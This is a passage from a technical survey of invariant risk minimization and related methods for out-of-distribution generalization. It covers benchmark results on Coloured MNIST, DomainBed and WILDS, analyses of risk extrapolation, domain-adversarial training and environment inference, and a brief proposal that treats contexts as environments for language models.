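| Test accuracy, % | 64 units | 160 units | 390 units | 640 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.9 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| IRMv1 | 59.8 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
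| Sparse IRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| ERM without colour | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |

Enlarging the network beyond 160 units made IRMv1 less accurate. With only 20,000 images, its accuracy fell by 27 points between 160 and 640 units.

A small network trained on the representation could recover an image's colour 89% of the time after IRMv1, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, after Sparse IRM. A classifier may not use all the information in its representation, but here the models' accuracies also suggest that IRMv1 still relied on colour.

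Sparse IRM only partly solved the problem on some data. On images that combine an object photograph with a handwritten digit, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 51.3% with IRMv1 to 63.9%, while training without the misleading digits gave 83.7%. The theory behind the method is also less settled than the original paper implies. In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee present their finite-sample analysis of the method as the first correct one.

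*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models* (Lin, Lian and Zhang, 2021) had compared ResNet-18 with the deeper ResNet-50 on the same kind of combined image. The photograph determined the label, except for random errors in 10% of labels. The digit matched the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test. A second experiment added two training environments, with match rates of 95% and 90%. The table includes the better of two versions of InvRat, another method for finding invariant features.

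| Test accuracy, % | ResNet-18, two environments | ResNet-18, four | ResNet-50, two | ResNet-50, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 32.0 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 51.8 |
| InvRat | 75.8 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |

With two environments, IRMv1 lost most of its advantage over ERM on the deeper network, though its results there varied widely between runs (a reported spread of 12.5 points). InvRat did well on the same network, so depth alone does not prevent a network from learning stable features. Adding two environments made IRMv1 worse on ResNet-18, although in the linear theory extra environments can only help. The new environments lay between the original two and made the digit slightly more reliable on average.

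Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, also attribute IRM's poor results on deep networks mainly to overfitting, and prove that IRM reduces to ERM when the network overfits. To address this, they add Bayesian inference to IRM. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the Bayesian version reached 59.3% on the combined images, between IRMv1 and Sparse IRM.

### When the environment predicts the label

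The IRM constraint does not exclude features that identify the environment, and IRM can fail badly when the environment in turn predicts the label.

Suppose that 80% of patients are sick in one hospital and 20% in another, and each scanner leaves a mark that identifies its hospital. Sick is coded as 1 and healthy as −1. A predictor that reads only the mark can output 0.6 for the first hospital and −0.6 for the second. These are the average labels, so no change to the final classifier would lower the loss in either hospital, and the penalty is zero. The loss is 0.32, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. In a third hospital, its output would depend on which of the two scanners that hospital's scanner resembled.

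Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall dramatically when the environment strongly influences both the label and an unstable feature. The original Coloured MNIST does not expose this weakness, because both labels are about equally common in every environment, so they built variants that do. As a remedy, they also require the representation to have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. A representation that encoded the scanner mark would violate this requirement, because sick patients in the two hospitals have different marks.

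### Limits on data and computation

How much data a learner needs depends on how much the environments differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) measures this with a diversity parameter, γ. For each unstable feature j, let mₑⱼ be its average in environment e among examples with the same stable features. Then

γ² = E[maxⱼ (maxₑ mₑⱼ − minₑ mₑⱼ)²],

where the outer average runs over the values of the stable features. If environments only shift the averages of the unstable features, γ is simply the largest shift in any one feature between any two environments.

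γ can be large even when only one feature changes, so the paper's main result on sample size also requires the environments to differ in every unstable direction. If k of the d features are stable, this takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold in a different model.

Under these conditions, and some regularity assumptions, the best possible estimate of the stable subspace from n examples in each of E environments has an expected squared error proportional to

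k(d − k) / (n · E · γ²).

The critical sample size per environment is proportional to k(d − k)/(E · γ²). With fewer than half that many examples per environment, no method can guarantee an error below a fixed constant. The numerator, k(d − k), is the number of parameters needed to specify the subspace, which is 64 if 4 of 20 features are stable. If γ is halved, a learner needs four times as many examples for the same accuracy.

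In a simulation, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features the learner identified from 20% to 100%. Real training runs are harder to interpret. On Coloured MNIST with γ = 0, IRM correctly classified 61% of images in the worst group, compared with 54% for ERM. The environments do not differ when γ = 0, so they provide no information about which features are stable, and this gain must have another cause.

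These limits assume unlimited computing time. The paper's other main result is that a fast algorithm may fail even when there is enough data. The proof starts from a problem in which a label Y depends on many features Z only through v, a single hidden combination of a few of them. An exhaustive search can find v from a number of examples polynomial in the problem's size, but the paper assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it, even approximately.

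To turn this into a problem about invariance, the proof draws such data separately for each environment and adds one unstable feature,

W = μₑ · Y + noise,

where μₑ differs between environments. Now v has a stable relation to the label and W does not. An exhaustive search can identify v by rewarding accurate prediction and penalising differences between environments. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to v would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works with only two environments.

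The conclusion depends on the assumption, which is motivated by the planted clique problem of finding a small hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm solves this problem, but the paper states that its assumption does not follow from known results about planted cliques.

The hard part of the problem used in the proof is finding v, which would be just as hard in a single environment without W. A learner can easily see that W is unstable by comparing its covariance with the label in two environments. The theorem thus concerns cases in which the stable feature is itself hard to find.

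The result describes the worst case, and the paper lists several kinds of structure that make the problem easier. One is that simple correlations with the label vary for the unstable features but not for the stable ones, which is roughly true of Coloured MNIST. In simulations with 20 features, an exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. These simulations illustrate the gap but do not test the theorem, because they did not use the hard problem from the proof.

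### Does IRM recover causal features?

Some recent accounts of IRM are much more optimistic. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states that, given a structural causal model and sufficiently diverse environments, any solution to the IRM objective recovers a representation containing all the relevant information about the causal features. The proof cites "Theorem 1" of Arjovsky and colleagues, but their paper has no Theorem 1, because it numbers examples, definitions and theorems in one sequence that starts with the three-variable example. The closest result is Theorem 9, which covers only linear representations, while Fokoué's claim has no such limit. Theorem 9 also does not require the stable features to be causes of the label. It assumes a representation that is already invariant across the training environments and concludes that this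 invariance extends to the other environments. It does not conclude that the representation keeps all the useful stable features.

Fokoué also treats a feature whose relation to the label never changes as "invariant and hence causal", but such a feature can be an effect of the label, as in model B.

Fokoué assumes that the environments cover all possible interventions, so that only the direct causes of the label have a stable relation to it. But Fokoué then recommends IRMv1 for detecting pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, which cover only a small part of the possible interventions. The signs that a classifier should use in an X-ray are also effects of the disease rather than causes of it.

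## Other invariance objectives and the choice of environments

IRM requires one final classifier to be optimal in every environment. Other methods require other quantities, such as the risk or the distribution of features, to be equal across environments. A useful test for them is the version of the two-bit example in which IRMv1 fails. In that version, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. The best predictor that uses only shape, 0.8 · X1, has a loss of 0.18 in all three environments.

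Two numbers, p and q, describe each predictor compared here. The predictor outputs p · X1 when shape and colour agree and q · X1 when they disagree, so it ignores colour if p = q.

### The lowest worst-group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk instead of the average:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ(f) over f.

It assumes that test data will be a mixture of the training environments. A mixture never has a higher risk than its worst component, so the largest training risk is then the worst-case risk.

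Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this method stays close to ordinary training. They allow a baseline rₑ for each environment, which stops noisy environments from dominating. Minimising the largest value of Rₑ(f) − rₑ is the same as minimising a number M subject to

Rₑ(f) − rₑ ≤ M in every environment e.

Under standard regularity conditions, the solution comes with weights λₑ ≥ 0 such that

Σₑ λₑ ∇Rₑ(f) = 0.

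The solution is therefore a stationary point of the weighted average loss Σₑ λₑRₑ(f). With a convex loss, ERM would find the same predictor if we mixed the environments in the proportions λₑ.

In the test case, group DRO puts all the weight on the environment where colour is wrong 25% of the time. The result is p = 0.93 and q = 0.50, with a test loss of 0.28. In the three-variable model, it puts the weight on the environment with σ² = 20, and X2, the effect, gets a coefficient of 0.952. ERM on the pooled data would give X2 a coefficient of 0.938, so group DRO relies on the effect slightly more.

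Group DRO can give a very different result with different groups. Suppose the dataset records colour, and we put the examples whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in another. Any rate of agreement between colour and label corresponds to a mixture of these two groups, so group DRO now minimises the worst-case loss over all rates, and the solution is the shape predictor. Researchers usually apply group DRO to Waterbirds this way, with one group for each combination of bird and background. This grouping is possible only if someone has identified the unwanted feature and recorded it.

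### Equal risks

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, go beyond mixtures. They assume that test environments may differ from the training environments in the same direction as these differ from each other, but by more. A predictor's risk is linear in the data distribution, so we can extrapolate it. In the test case, the losses at colour rates of 20% and 25% determine the loss at 90%:

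R(90%) = 14 · R(25%) − 13 · R(20%).

Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) minimises the worst extrapolated risk:

minimise max Σₑ λₑRₑ(f), where Σₑ λₑ = 1 and every λₑ ≥ λ_min.

Setting λ_min = 0 gives group DRO, and negative values extend the range. The table shows the result for the test case.

| λ_min | Highest colour rate covered | p | q | Loss where colour is wrong 25% | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
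| 0 (group DRO) | 25% | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.161 | 0.280 |
| −1 | 30% | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.162 | 0.246 |
| −3 | 40% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.169 | 0.205 |
| −5 or lower | 50% or more | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

At a colour rate of 50%, colour is uninformative about the label, and no predictor has a loss below 0.18. The shape predictor has this loss at every rate, so it is the solution once the range reaches 50%, even if the range does not extend to the test rate of 90%. At λ_min = −5, the lower end of the range is a colour rate of −5%, which no real dataset could have. Krueger and colleagues accept such impossible distributions as a by-product of extrapolation.

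As λ_min falls towards minus infinity, MM-REx forces all the training risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version, V-REx, more stable and more effective:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · (variance of the training risks).

We can work out which predictors have equal risks in the test case. As the colour rate rises, the loss changes at the rate

½ (q − p)(0.8(p + q) − 2).

This is zero only if p = q or p + q = 2.5. The best predictor with p = q is the shape predictor, with a loss of 0.18. The best one with p + q = 2.5 has p = q = 1.25 and a loss of 0.28. Requiring equal risks therefore selects the shape predictor, whereas IRMv1 selects a predictor that relies on colour in this case. The ERM predictor's risks are already close, at 0.150 and 0.161, so the shape predictor has a lower V-REx objective than ERM only if β exceeds about 1,600.

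Krueger and colleagues prove that requiring equal risks across environments can identify the causes of the label under three assumptions: the features include all the label's direct causes, the environments come from interventions on the features, and the label is equally predictable at every input. For linear models, it is enough to set each feature to three different values, one per environment, which means 30 environments for ten features. If a predictor has the wrong coefficients, its risk is a quadratic function of the value we choose. A quadratic function can take the same value at most twice, so the risks in the three environments can't all be equal. Their result for nonlinear models requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the features.

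The method fails when the noise in the label differs between environments. In the three-variable model, the predictor w1 · X1 + w2 · X2 has the expected squared error

σ²(1 − w1 − w2)² + σ²(1 − w2)² + w2².

The risk of the predictor w1X1 + w2X2 is the same for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if w1 = 0 and w2 = 1. The causal predictor, X1, has risks of 10 and 20, so requiring equal risks excludes it. This leaves only X2, an effect of the label, which has a risk of 1 in both environments but fails completely if someone sets X2 to an arbitrary value. IRM keeps X1 because the average label for a given X1 is the same in both environments. In simulations where the label noise varied between environments, Krueger and colleagues also found that IRM succeeded and their method did poorly.

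A similar problem arises when one environment has harder inputs. Suppose the best possible classifier makes errors on 5% of sharp X-rays and 25% of blurred ones. Its error rate is 7% in a hospital where 10% of the images are blurred, and 15% in a hospital where half are blurred. No classifier can get below 15% in the second hospital, so equalizing the two error rates requires doing worse in the first.

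Risk extrapolation directs training towards whichever environment has the higher loss, which is useful if the extra error there is avoidable. When only the distribution of inputs changes, the best unrestricted predictor is the same in every environment, so the IRM constraint does not push the model to improve on rare or difficult inputs.

### Equal feature distributions

Domain-adversarial training makes the distribution of the features equal. It comes from domain adaptation, where a learner has labelled examples from one environment and unlabelled examples from another. A second network, the discriminator d, learns to guess the environment from the features Φ(X), while training pushes Φ to make those guesses fail. With several labelled environments, the objective is

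minimise over Φ and w, maximise over d: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) − μ · (loss of d),

where μ sets the strength of the adversarial part. If training succeeds completely, P(Φ(X)) is the same in every environment. The method assumes that the useful features already have this property.

In the two-bit example, shape alone and colour alone each equal 1 half the time in every environment. The distribution of the pair varies across environments, because how often shape and colour agree depends on the colour rate. A representation with equal distributions can therefore keep shape, colour or nothing, but not both. In the test case, shape predicts better, so the method correctly keeps shape. In the original example, where shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour 15% on average, colour alone has a training loss of 0.255 and shape alone 0.375. The method therefore keeps colour, and its test loss is 1.305.

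Equal feature distributions can also force errors when class proportions change. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a source environment in which half the labels are positive and a target environment in which 90% are. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts a positive label for only half of the target examples, so it is wrong on at least 40% of them. Arjovsky and colleagues state that its accuracy is at most 20%, but the limit in their example is 60%. A classifier trained on the source without this constraint would have worked on the target too.

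The usual justification for matching distributions is a bound on the error at the target:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the feature distributions + κ.

κ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any classifier using Φ could have. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that users of the bound often treat κ as a constant, although it depends on Φ. In the original two-bit example, with the pooled training data as the source and the test environment as the target, the distance is zero for both features, but κ is 0.5 for shape and 0.95 for colour. The bound for colour is above 1, so it does not limit the target error.

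A conditional version matches the feature distributions across environments separately for each label. This excludes colour in the two-bit example, but it fails if the causes of the label become more or less common. Suppose the digit determines the label, apart from random errors, and environments differ only in how often each digit appears. The digit's relation to the label is then the same in every environment, but the mix of digits within each class changes, so a representation that keeps the digit violates the condition. For inputs with finitely many values, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the condition excludes every useful representation under almost any change in the inputs' frequencies.

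### An equilibrium between classifiers

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's constraint but enforce it differently. They give each of the m training environments its own final classifier wₑ and make predictions with the average,

w_av = (w₁ + … + w_m)/m.

The classifiers are in a Nash equilibrium if no change to a single classifier would lower the risk in its own environment. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment.

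The average classifiers at equilibrium are exactly IRM's invariant predictors. With all the other classifiers fixed, we can still give the average any value by choosing environment e's classifier, wₑ. So if no change to wₑ would lower the risk in e, the average is already optimal there. The proof requires that adding two allowed classifiers, or multiplying one by a number, gives another allowed classifier. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so do ReLU networks of unlimited depth. Because the classifiers can be nonlinear, the method can enforce more than IRMv1, which only tests rescaling.

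The equilibrium depends on the representation. In the test case, if Φ keeps only shape, 0.8 · X1 is optimal in both environments and the updates settle there. If Φ keeps both features, the best value of q is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, so each round of updates lowers one classifier's value by 0.23 and raises the other's by 0.23, and this continues indefinitely. If we cap the outputs, one classifier reaches its cap and the average settles at p = 0.93 and q = 0.38, so it still relies on colour.

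Ahuja and colleagues prove that learning the representation Φ is unnecessary under certain conditions, including that Φ is invertible and that an invariant predictor exists. The test case does not meet these conditions because an invertible representation keeps colour, and with unrestricted classifiers, no predictor built on such a representation is optimal in both environments.

### An information bottleneck

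A representation can satisfy IRM's constraint and still contain features it doesn't need. Suppose shape (X1) and colour (X2) are each coded as 1 or −1. Shape determines the label exactly, and colour copies the shape with an error rate that varies between environments. The signs of X1 and of 2 · X1 + X2 both give the correct label in every training environment. If the colours at test are three times as intense, so that X2 is 3 or −3, the second rule is wrong whenever colour and shape disagree.

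In 2021, Kartik Ahuja and other co-authors proposed adding an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries:

minimise the entropy of Φ(X),  
subject to an average risk of at most r and a final classifier that is optimal in every environment.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, in bits. In this example, X1 has an entropy of one bit. If colour matches shape 80% of the time, 2 · X1 + X2 takes four values and has an entropy of 1.72 bits, so the bottleneck selects X1.

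The bottleneck would also help in the case where IRMv1 fails, since the shape predictor's output has an entropy of one bit and the IRMv1 predictor's has about 1.9. But r has to be at least 0.18 there for the shape predictor to qualify, and below 0.5 to exclude the constant 0, which has zero entropy and would otherwise be selected. The bottleneck also assumes that the stable features are the simplest ones that predict well enough, so it does not protect against an unstable feature that is simpler and passes the other constraints.

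### Splitting one dataset

All these methods need environments, and many datasets come without them. Splitting the data at random, the easiest way to create them, adds no information. If we shuffle the pooled data of the original two-bit example and cut them in half, colour disagrees with the label about 15% of the time in each half, and any difference between the halves is sampling error. The ERM predictor is then optimal in both halves and has the same risk in each, so IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO all return it.

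Peters and colleagues describe merging environments as a trade-off, because larger pools make each statistical test more powerful but leave fewer differences between environments from which to identify causes.

Splitting the data by a recorded variable can create real differences between groups, but it can also make the relation we want to find unstable. Splitting the two-bit data by colour, an effect of the label, does this to the relation between shape and label, as shown earlier. Splitting by the label itself is worse, because every image then has label 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and even a constant predictor fails IRM's constraint.

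Under the rule from Peters and colleagues given earlier, a safe split uses a variable that the label does not influence. The year in which a hospital took an X-ray would qualify, but whether the patient has a drain would not. The rule guarantees that the split does no harm, but not that the groups differ enough to reveal the causes. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the causal graph.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

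Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to find a useful split automatically. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference classifier by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Hold this classifier fixed and give every example i a probability qᵢ of belonging to each environment. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
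3. Train a new classifier by IRM, group DRO or a similar method on the inferred environments.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier uses only colour, the split that violates invariance most puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then disagrees with the label in 0% and 100% of examples in the two environments, instead of 10% and 20%. For the predictor 0.7 · X2, this raises the IRMv1 penalty about 150-fold, from 0.0098 to 1.46. This may explain why the inferred environments gave slightly better results on Coloured MNIST than the original ones.

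In models A and B, the split does not break the rule of Peters and colleagues, even though it uses the label. Whether colour matches the label depends only on N2, the noise in the equation X2 = Y · N2. The label does not influence N2 in these models, and the relation between shape and label is the same in both groups.

A faster version of step 2 sorts the examples by the reference classifier's output and, within each range of outputs, puts the two labels in different environments. This gives the useful split described above if it separates the reference classifier's correct answers from its errors. But if it puts label 1 in the same environment for every range, it splits the whole dataset by label and leaves no useful invariant predictor. Creager and colleagues note that several splits can violate invariance equally.

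The method also depends on the reference classifier making errors because it relies on the spurious feature. In the test case, shape is the better feature, so the sign of the ERM predictor follows shape. Separating its errors from its correct answers gives one environment in which shape is always right and another in which it is always wrong. Colour is wrong 22.5% of the time in both, so it looks stable. IRM on these environments would select the colour predictor 0.55 · X2, which has a test loss of 1.09, compared with 0.18 for the shape predictor.

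Creager and colleagues found this pattern on Coloured MNIST by varying the share of flipped labels. When more than 20% were flipped, EIIL matched or exceeded IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference classifier worked better than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn easy features such as the background first. They leave open how to choose the reference classifier in general, but suggest using validation data with the expected kind of shift.

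Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering environments with XRM*, address the choice of reference classifier. They train two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network makes a confident mistake on an example from the other's half, they train the other network to make the same mistake, which increases both networks' reliance on unstable features. They use the number of copied mistakes to guide their choice of training settings, then assign each example to an environment according to whether the network that was not trained on it misclassifies it.

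Held-out examples matter because a large network can memorise its training data and so make no mistakes on it. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of XRM, suggests that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most examples and memorise the exceptions. If so, the held-out mistakes are mainly the exceptions, such as cows on beaches. But the simple pattern might be the stable one.

### Why inference needs an outside assumption

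No method can infer the right environments from inputs and labels alone in every case. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this with two models that produce the same pooled data as the original two-bit example:

- Shape causes the label and is wrong 25% of the time. Colour is an effect of the label and is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.
- Colour causes the label and is wrong 15% of the time. Shape is an effect of the label and is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other.

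The stable feature is shape in one model and colour in the other. Once we pool the environments, every combination of shape, colour and label has the same probability in both, so an algorithm that sees only the pooled data cannot distinguish the two models. Lin and colleagues prove a general theorem. For any distribution produced by a process of this kind, they construct another process with the same distribution but different stable features.

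The first model describes Coloured MNIST. Lin and colleagues built a second image dataset from the other model and compared several methods on both datasets. In each, the unstable correlation reverses at test time.

| Test accuracy, % | Colour unstable | Shape unstable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, inferred environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL treats colour as the unstable feature in both datasets because the ERM reference relies on colour. If colour causes the label, N2 is the noise in the label's equation, so splitting the data by N2 destroys the stable relation between colour and label. EIIL's success on Coloured MNIST thus depends on the assumption that the stronger correlation is the unstable one, which is true in that dataset.

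Lin and colleagues propose using extra information Z about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ(Z) divides the examples among K environments, and training solves

minimise over Φ and w, maximise over ρ and w₁, …, w_K:  
R(w∘Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w∘Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ∘Φ)].

The bracketed term is the amount by which a separate final classifier for environment k would reduce the loss. The method looks for the split into environments that makes this reduction largest, and for a representation that keeps the reduction small even under that split.

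For choosing among named features, Lin and colleagues prove that, together with some technical assumptions, two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- Given the stable features, no split based on Z says anything more about the label.
- For every unstable feature, some split based on Z changes its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues define the stable features as the direct causes of the label. If an effect of the label always has the same relation to the label, it breaks the second condition, and the method keeps it as a feature. The first condition rules out splitting the data by any variable Z that is itself a cause or an effect of the label. In a test on classifying land cover from satellite data, splitting by location worked better on new regions than splitting by climate, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the climate variables containing information about the label.

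The conditions can be hard to check. In another test, the task was to detect smiling in portraits where smiling correlated with gender. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.6% with one extra attribute to 67.3% with seven, which suggests that more attributes helped expose the unstable feature. However, one of the seven was "high cheekbones", which may partly be an effect of the label because smiling raises the cheeks.

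### Contexts as environments for language models

For a language model, the natural counterpart of an environment is the context in which someone asks a question, an idea that Lopez-Paz credits to *Context is Environment* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024). The context might be a persona, an academic discipline, a way of framing the question or a language. In November 2026, Lopez-Paz proposed a procedure that has the model generate its own contexts:

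1. Give the model a question and ask which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question once from each perspective, with its reasoning if available.
3. Show it all the answers and ask what they have in common.
4. Keep the common part as the final answer, and optionally train the model on it.

Lopez-Paz's procedure asks a model the same question in several contexts and looks for what the answers share. For example, the model could assess a list of symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The shared answer may be one that the model would rarely give in any single context. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. An existing technique, self-consistency, instead asks the question repeatedly in one context and takes a majority vote.

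Lopez-Paz gives a reason this might work better than IRM did for classifiers. A label such as "waterbird" does not show which features led to it, whereas a written explanation may mention the water in the background. Comparing explanations could reveal where the reasoning depends on the context. The comparison is only useful if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

The proposal is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments. He notes that the result can only be as good as the contexts the model generates, and that comparing too many may leave an answer too general to be useful. Because contexts from a single model are not independent sources, comparing them can expose the effects of framing but not an error that runs through the whole training corpus. If a model had learned from all its sources that Berlin is the capital of France, it might give that answer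 from every perspective. Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to catch such errors.

The procedure for language models also differs from IRM in that it has no labels. IRM compares predictions with observed labels in each environment, whereas this procedure can measure whether answers agree but not whether they are correct.

The right choice of environments also depends on the purpose. One option Lopez-Paz suggests for a model that keeps learning after release is to retain only what holds across unrelated groups of users. Time periods would be the wrong environments for such a model, because it would discard anything that had only recently become true.

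## Experiments comparing invariance methods with ordinary training

On Coloured MNIST, IRM beat ERM by about 50 points in test accuracy, but IRM's four inventors had built that dataset to make ERM fail. Two of them, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then ran a much broader comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of programs for testing domain generalisation, the task of predicting well in an environment absent from the training data. Earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so a gain credited to a new method could have come from any of these differences instead.

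### DomainBed

The published version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), covers 14 methods and seven image datasets, each divided into environments. The environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches in PACS, and different camera sites in Terra Incognita, a dataset of animal photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total. Except on the digit datasets, every method started from the same pre-trained ResNet-50 and used the same random crops and colour changes.

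They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- Hold back a fifth of each training environment and choose the network with the highest accuracy on these images. This assumes that test images resemble training images.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the environment left out. This assumes that the training and test environments come from a common source.
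- Choose the network with the highest accuracy on images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, and they limited it to 20 looks at the test environment, with no early stopping.

The table shows accuracy in per cent under the first and third rules.

| Dataset | ERM, training images | IRM, training images | ERM, test images | IRM, test images |
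|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

Under the first rule, IRM's average was 1.2 points below ERM's, mostly because of DomainNet. CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the features similar across environments, had the highest average, 67.5%. No method's lead over ERM was statistically significant. According to the paper's text, no method leads ERM by more than one point under any rule, but in its results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under the second rule (65.0% against 63.2%).

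The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of training method. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) by 3.7 points. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from DomainBed that gains reported before the benchmark came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

### How tuning on test data creates an advantage

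IRM clearly leads in only one row of the table, Coloured MNIST, and only when its settings were chosen on test images. Under the first rule, both methods scored about 52%, close to what a classifier that uses the best feature in the pooled training data would score. DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn. When the held-out environment is the one where colour reverses, such a classifier uses colour and is right about 10% of the time. In the other two cases, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour is wrong about half the time there, and the classifier uses shape instead and is right up to 75% of the time. The average of the three is about 53%.

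IRM did no better because the first rule, which chooses λ by the loss on held-back training data, works against its penalty. In the two-bit example, the ERM predictor has a lower training loss than the shape predictor, so this rule would set λ to 0, which turns IRM into ERM. On Coloured MNIST, the second rule leaves only one environment for training, because one is held out for testing and another for validation, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

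The link between colour and label is reversed in the test environment, so tuning on test images favours a large λ. This tuning raised ERM's accuracy by 6.3 points and IRM's by 15.7, leaving IRM 9.9 points ahead. The lead shows that some IRM settings give a more stable classifier, but not that anyone could find them without labelled test data, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. If a researcher tuned IRM on test images and ERM on training images, IRM would appear to lead by 16.2 points. The original Coloured MNIST experiment had a similar imbalance.

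Choosing networks by their test accuracy also inflates the reported accuracy, because some networks score well by luck. If 20 networks are equally good on average, but their accuracies in one test environment vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 20 will typically score about 3.7 points above the average. Methods with more settings to try gain more from this effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

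### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets whose environments differ for natural reasons. They chose settings on a separate group of environments that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. For wildlife photographs, for instance, the training, validation and test images came from different cameras. The validation data therefore measures performance under a shift without tuning on the test environment.

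The table covers the nine datasets on which they tested IRM. The measures differ between tasks, but a higher score is always better. "No shift" is ERM's score on comparison data without the change of environment, or on the average group instead of the worst group.

| Task | Environments | ERM, no shift | ERM, shift | IRM, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
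| Tumours in tissue | Hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Genetic changes in cells | Laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Activity of molecules | Molecular scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Toxic comments | Demographic groups | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| Land use | Years and regions | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Wealth of an area | Countries, town or country | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sentiment of reviews | Reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
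| Code completion | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 |

IRM scored lower than ERM on eight of the nine datasets. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the tumour images, repeated runs had standard deviations of 6.4 points for ERM and 8.1 for IRM. IRM scored higher only on the toxic comments. Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to their program, which showed the network extra examples from minority groups whenever it trained with IRM. Group DRO scored higher than both methods on the toxic comments, at 70.0%.

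ERM's scores fell substantially under every shift, leaving plenty of room for improvement. To check whether the test environments were simply harder, Koh and colleagues trained models on a mixture that included the test distribution, where the data allowed it. These models did well on both the original training distribution and the test distribution.

The wildlife data alone come from 323 cameras, so a shortage of environments cannot fully explain IRM's results. One possible reason is label shift, since the mix of species may differ between cameras. Under label shift in an anticausal task, IRM's constraint conflicts with accuracy.

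In contrast to the DomainBed results, Koh and colleagues found that validating on new environments generally gave results as good as or better than validating on familiar ones. They suggest that the number of environments may explain the difference, since DomainBed's datasets have only a few, and these can be as different as cartoons and photographs.

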